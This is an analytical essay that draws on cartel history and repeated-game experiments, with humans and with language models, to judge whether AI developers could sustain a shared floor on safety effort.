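Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, but some of these endings began when a member decided to leave. In the wax cartel, Shell applied for leniency in March 2005, a month after the members had failed to agree on prices. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and the company did not report a more successful one in the chemical methylglucamine. In both cases a company gave up an agreement that had become less valuable, as the theory predicts.

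About a sixth of the cartels broke up before any authority acted, because members cheated or because outsiders took too much of the market. The six that ended mainly through cheating had lasted 7.7 years on average, and those that ended because of outside competition had lasted 6.4. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members abandoned their cartel the following year.

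In an earlier review of the wider literature, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels failed most often because new competitors entered or members disagreed over terms, and only occasionally because members cheated. Theorists have concentrated on cheating, so a floor could pass all their tests of patience and detection and still fail because the parties couldn't agree on how to adjust it.

A cartel raises prices, which attracts new entrants. A safety floor doesn't reward outsiders in that way, but it leaves them free to put a larger share of their resources into capabilities than members can. The main danger to a floor is therefore that existing outsiders catch up.

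The number of members, which ranged from two to 35 and averaged 7.4, had no clear effect on how long the 81 cartels lasted. This is surprising because, in the simple model of a price cartel, each new member raises the patience required. Many of the larger cartels relied on a trade association, which may explain part of the result. Cartels with an active trade association were less likely to collapse from within but more likely to be broken up by the authorities, since the association made them more visible and kept records.

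The developers' planned standards body could similarly help stabilize their agreement. Its records would also be useful to antitrust authorities, so the developers would need to establish that the agreement was lawful before relying on it.

### Which members were too impatient

Economists can't observe a firm's discount rate directly, so Levenstein and Suslow used two substitutes to test whether impatience weakens cartels. One was the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. The other was whether any member earned too little to cover its interest payments.

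Having a member in financial distress significantly increased the risk that a cartel would collapse from within, which includes a member turning the others in. The Treasury bill rate had no significant effect. A company that may not survive the year needs cash at once and has little to fear from later punishment. Its stronger rivals may also prefer to drive it out of business rather than keep cooperating.

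*Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow, reached a different result on interest rates. It analysed more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Real rates subtract inflation, so they measure the cost of waiting better than the Treasury bill rate does. The sample also covers a longer period, with larger swings in interest rates. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

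The weakest member's finances may matter more to a safety effort floor than the average cost of capital. A developer with large computing commitments and slowing revenue could become impatient even while its rivals had plenty of cash. An evaluator could watch for this in published accounts, without access to confidential research.

Levenstein and Suslow tested several measures of growth, recession and unexpected demand in their sample of 81 cartels, and none had a significant effect on how long the cartels lasted. This does not support the theory that agreements are weakest in booms, but business cycles were mild in the period studied. Earlier studies that covered the Great Depression and the Second World War found that large shocks shortened cartels' lives.

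### Keeping accounts and settling differences

Four fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. A third had rules for compensating members that sold less than their share. Only 19% are known to have punished a member for breaking the agreement, although nearly all relied on the threat of punishment.

The vitamin A cartel assigned each producer a yearly quota. A producer selling too fast had to slow down so the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others to make up for their lost sales.

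The citric acid cartel, which operated from about July 1991 to June 1995, had a similar rule. A company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had fallen short. Senior executives set the broad terms, while lower-level managers ran the cartel from day to day and shared monthly sales figures. The lysine cartel worked in much the same way and ended in 1995, after an insider at ADM, its American member, cooperated with the FBI.

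These purchases removed most of the reward for overselling. Suppose the cartel price is 10 per ton and production costs 6. A firm that sells 20 tons too many gains 80. If it must then buy 20 tons from the others at the cartel price instead of producing them itself, its costs rise by 80, which cancels the gain. The firms don't need to decide whether the overselling was deliberate, because the rule is the same either way.

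Some European cartels wanted accurate totals without revealing each member's figures. Makers of cartonboard, a packaging material, reported their orders, production, sales and capacity to Fides, a Swiss company that combined the figures and returned totals that were in principle anonymous. Makers of insulated heating pipes went further and had their own auditors certify each firm's yearly sales, then exchanged the certificates.

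Developers could adapt the compensation rule by requiring anyone that falls short of the floor to make up the missing points in the next period. In the running example, a developer that spends 8% instead of 10% gains 1.6 units. Spending 12% in the next period then costs it 2.4, because each additional point of safety effort is more expensive than the last. It therefore has no reason to fall short if its discount factor δ is at least 0.67. For a shortfall of x points, the condition is

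δ ≥ (10 − x) / (10 + x)

This rule deters small shortfalls less well than large ones. At δ = 0.78, a developer would still gain from any shortfall of up to about 1.2 points. Requiring 1.3 points of extra effort for each missing point would deter these shortfalls too.

The rule also needs a penalty for refusing to make up the difference. If refusal ended the floor, a developer with a δ of 0.78 would spend 12% for one period rather than refuse, because refusing would gain it 4.9 units immediately but lose it 8.8 in future earnings. It would not spend 15% to make up for a full breach, because refusing would then gain it 10 units. Compensation therefore suits ordinary shortfalls, but deliberate breaches need one of the stronger penalties described earlier.

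### Price wars as maintenance or as failure

In Green and Porter's theory, price wars are part of how a cartel survives. Porter tested this in 1983 on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain east from Chicago. In their review, Levenstein and Suslow judge that studies of the cartel, including Porter's, show fairly conclusively that its members switched between cooperating and competing.

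The meaning of the switches is harder to establish because a temporary price war can look the same as a breakdown followed by a new agreement. The northern railroads' pools generally lasted between two and five years, and each eventually broke down because of new competitors or secret cheating. A railroad pool in the American South cooperated for about three times as long as the Joint Executive Committee. Its lines may have competed less directly with each other.

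Other price wars began as arguments about terms. In the insulated pipe cartel, the Danish producer Løgstør refused the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, and prices in major markets then fell by 20%. The producers kept meeting, though for a time only in groups of two or three. Negotiation records show that bromine and tea producers also fought price wars over how to divide the market. These wars would be hard to distinguish from punishments from prices alone.

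Among the 81 cartels, those with compensation rules were significantly less likely to collapse from within, and those that had punished members were significantly more likely to. Levenstein and Suslow concluded, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Many cartels tolerated a little cheating or punished it only lightly, which most theoretical models don't predict.

The comparison doesn't show that compensation made cartels last longer. The data record whether a cartel ever used each practice, but not when. A cartel that lasted ten years had more time to set up a compensation scheme than one that lasted two, and members that trusted each other may have agreed on one more easily. But the timing problem can't explain the result for punishment, because a longer-lived cartel also had more time to punish. A more likely explanation is that cartels used punishment mainly where members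 already disagreed about the terms.

For developers, this would make the first few disputes after a floor took effect especially important. An agreement would resemble the more durable cartels if developers settled missed targets by adding safety work later, and the less durable ones if they treated every miss as a reason to retaliate.

### From profits to safety

Members of a cartel share a profit that arrives every month and is easy to count, and they can see it fall when the cartel collapses. Parties to a safety effort floor would share a cost and a reduction in risk. If the floor worked, they might see only that no serious accident had happened, which would also be the usual outcome if the risk had been low all along. A developer that doubted the danger could therefore conclude that its safety effort was achieving nothing.

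Cartels also had to work in secret. They generally avoided direct payments between members because these left a paper trail, and all 81 held face-to-face meetings. A lawful floor could use public reports and independent auditors hired under written contracts. But a ton of citric acid is easier to identify than a unit of safety research. The cartel record shows that rivals can run detailed systems of accounts and compensation for years without a court to enforce them, though not whether AI developers would value a floor enough to do the same.

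### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters can't let people play forever, so they usually decide at random after each round whether the game continues. If players care only about their total earnings, a 75% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.75. The players know the payoffs and the chance of continuing, but nobody knows which round will be the last.

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many experiments of this type in a 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. People cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but this condition alone didn't lead most of them to cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player would do.

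In the running example, a 10% floor can in theory hold at δ = 0.55, but each developer must be 82% sure that the other has adopted the grim trigger, compared with 25% at δ = 0.8. The survey's findings suggest that an agreement would usually fail at δ = 0.55 and would have a good chance of succeeding at δ = 0.8.

Players in these experiments often follow something like tit-for-tat, but some always cooperate or always defect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* notes in its discussion of the survey that players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, only weakly predict which strategy they choose.

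Noise changes which strategies succeed. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's intended move. A player who saw a defection therefore couldn't tell whether the other player had meant it. When the payoffs allowed cooperation to be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

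In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared three kinds of information while keeping the payoffs of the basic game the same. Players either learned each other's past moves exactly, both saw the same noisy signal, or each saw a separate noisy signal. They sustained cooperation in all three conditions, and used more complex and more lenient strategies when the signals were noisy.

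Both results favour an agreement that ignores a single doubtful report over one that ends at the first bad signal. The third condition in the second study is also encouraging, because theorists have found private signals especially difficult to handle. But a developer that knew the first bad report had no consequences could exploit this leniency and gain from a single breach, so the alarm level would still have to pass the tests described earlier.

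Laboratory studies can show whether people respond to patience, noise and doubt in the direction the theory predicts, but they can't establish the threshold for a real company. The participants are often students playing for small sums against strangers, and each decides alone. In an AI company, executives, boards and investors influence the decision. They know their rivals, can talk to them, and don't know the true payoffs.

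### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports an experiment with a game that more closely resembles AI development. The researchers recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more points per round, and a safe player whose rival was unsafe got only 0.6 points. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

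Unsafe development also exposed the winner, but not the loser, to the risk of a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 20% risk.

The next table shows a player's expected earnings if both players always make the same choice, and the share of participants' choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

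| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

At the 60% and 90% risk levels, two players who always chose safe development would have earned far more than two who always chose unsafe development. Participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a 10% group, which chose safe development significantly less often than the other groups.

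Some of the temptation comes from the prize structure. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can take one unsafe step, play safe from then on and win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, this earns about 97 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing safe. A small early breach is therefore much more profitable in this race than in the running example, where falling slightly short of the floor brings only a slight gain.

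Players' clearest tendency was to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one, controlling for the player's own previous choice, position and risk group. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, those who were behind played unsafe more often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and each choice depended on the whole history of the race, so the patterns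 don't establish cause and effect.

The copying supports one premise of using a grim trigger to enforce a safety effort floor, that people respond to unsafe behaviour by behaving unsafely themselves. It gives less support to the premise that fear of this response prevents the first breach. It also suggests that a false report of a breach could spread unsafe behaviour even if nobody had planned a punishment.

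The experiment leaves out the shared danger that gives developers a reason to want a floor. A setback hurt only the winner, so a player's caution never protected the opponent. Participants also couldn't negotiate, sign an agreement or send in an evaluator, so their behaviour shows how a race can unfold without a floor but doesn't show whether a floor would hold.

### Language models in the same race

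A month later, in August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models played the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs, stopping rule and three risk levels. The researchers compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Responses to risk also varied widely, as the shares of unsafe choices over whole races show:

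| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 83.8% | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, with unsafe choices almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

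Players with similar average rates of unsafe choices can still behave differently. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, even though their overall unsafe rates were nearly the same. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people on this measure, at 51%, but was unsafe less than half as often. Individual people also differed from each other much more than separate runs of the same model did.

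The researchers then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 83% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with group size, so these races can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

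Valid moves also don't prove that a model understood the game. The researchers tested understanding on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up the points for a single round without error. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2% of the time, and calculated expected earnings correctly only 16.7% of the time. Giving it the correct arithmetic for the current round raised its rate of unsafe choices from 52.0% to 60.8%. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but the researchers didn't give them this test.

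Instructions had a much larger effect than the rules of the game. The researchers told a model that the executive it represented had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. In the models they tested this way, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

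Simulations with language models therefore can't replace evidence about how companies would behave, because the person writing the prompt can produce almost any level of caution. They are more informative about AI agents that a developer might use to allocate its compute. If such agents behaved like the models in this study, whether they kept to a safety effort floor would depend heavily on how the developer worded their instructions, so an evaluator would have reason to read those instructions as well as the accounts.
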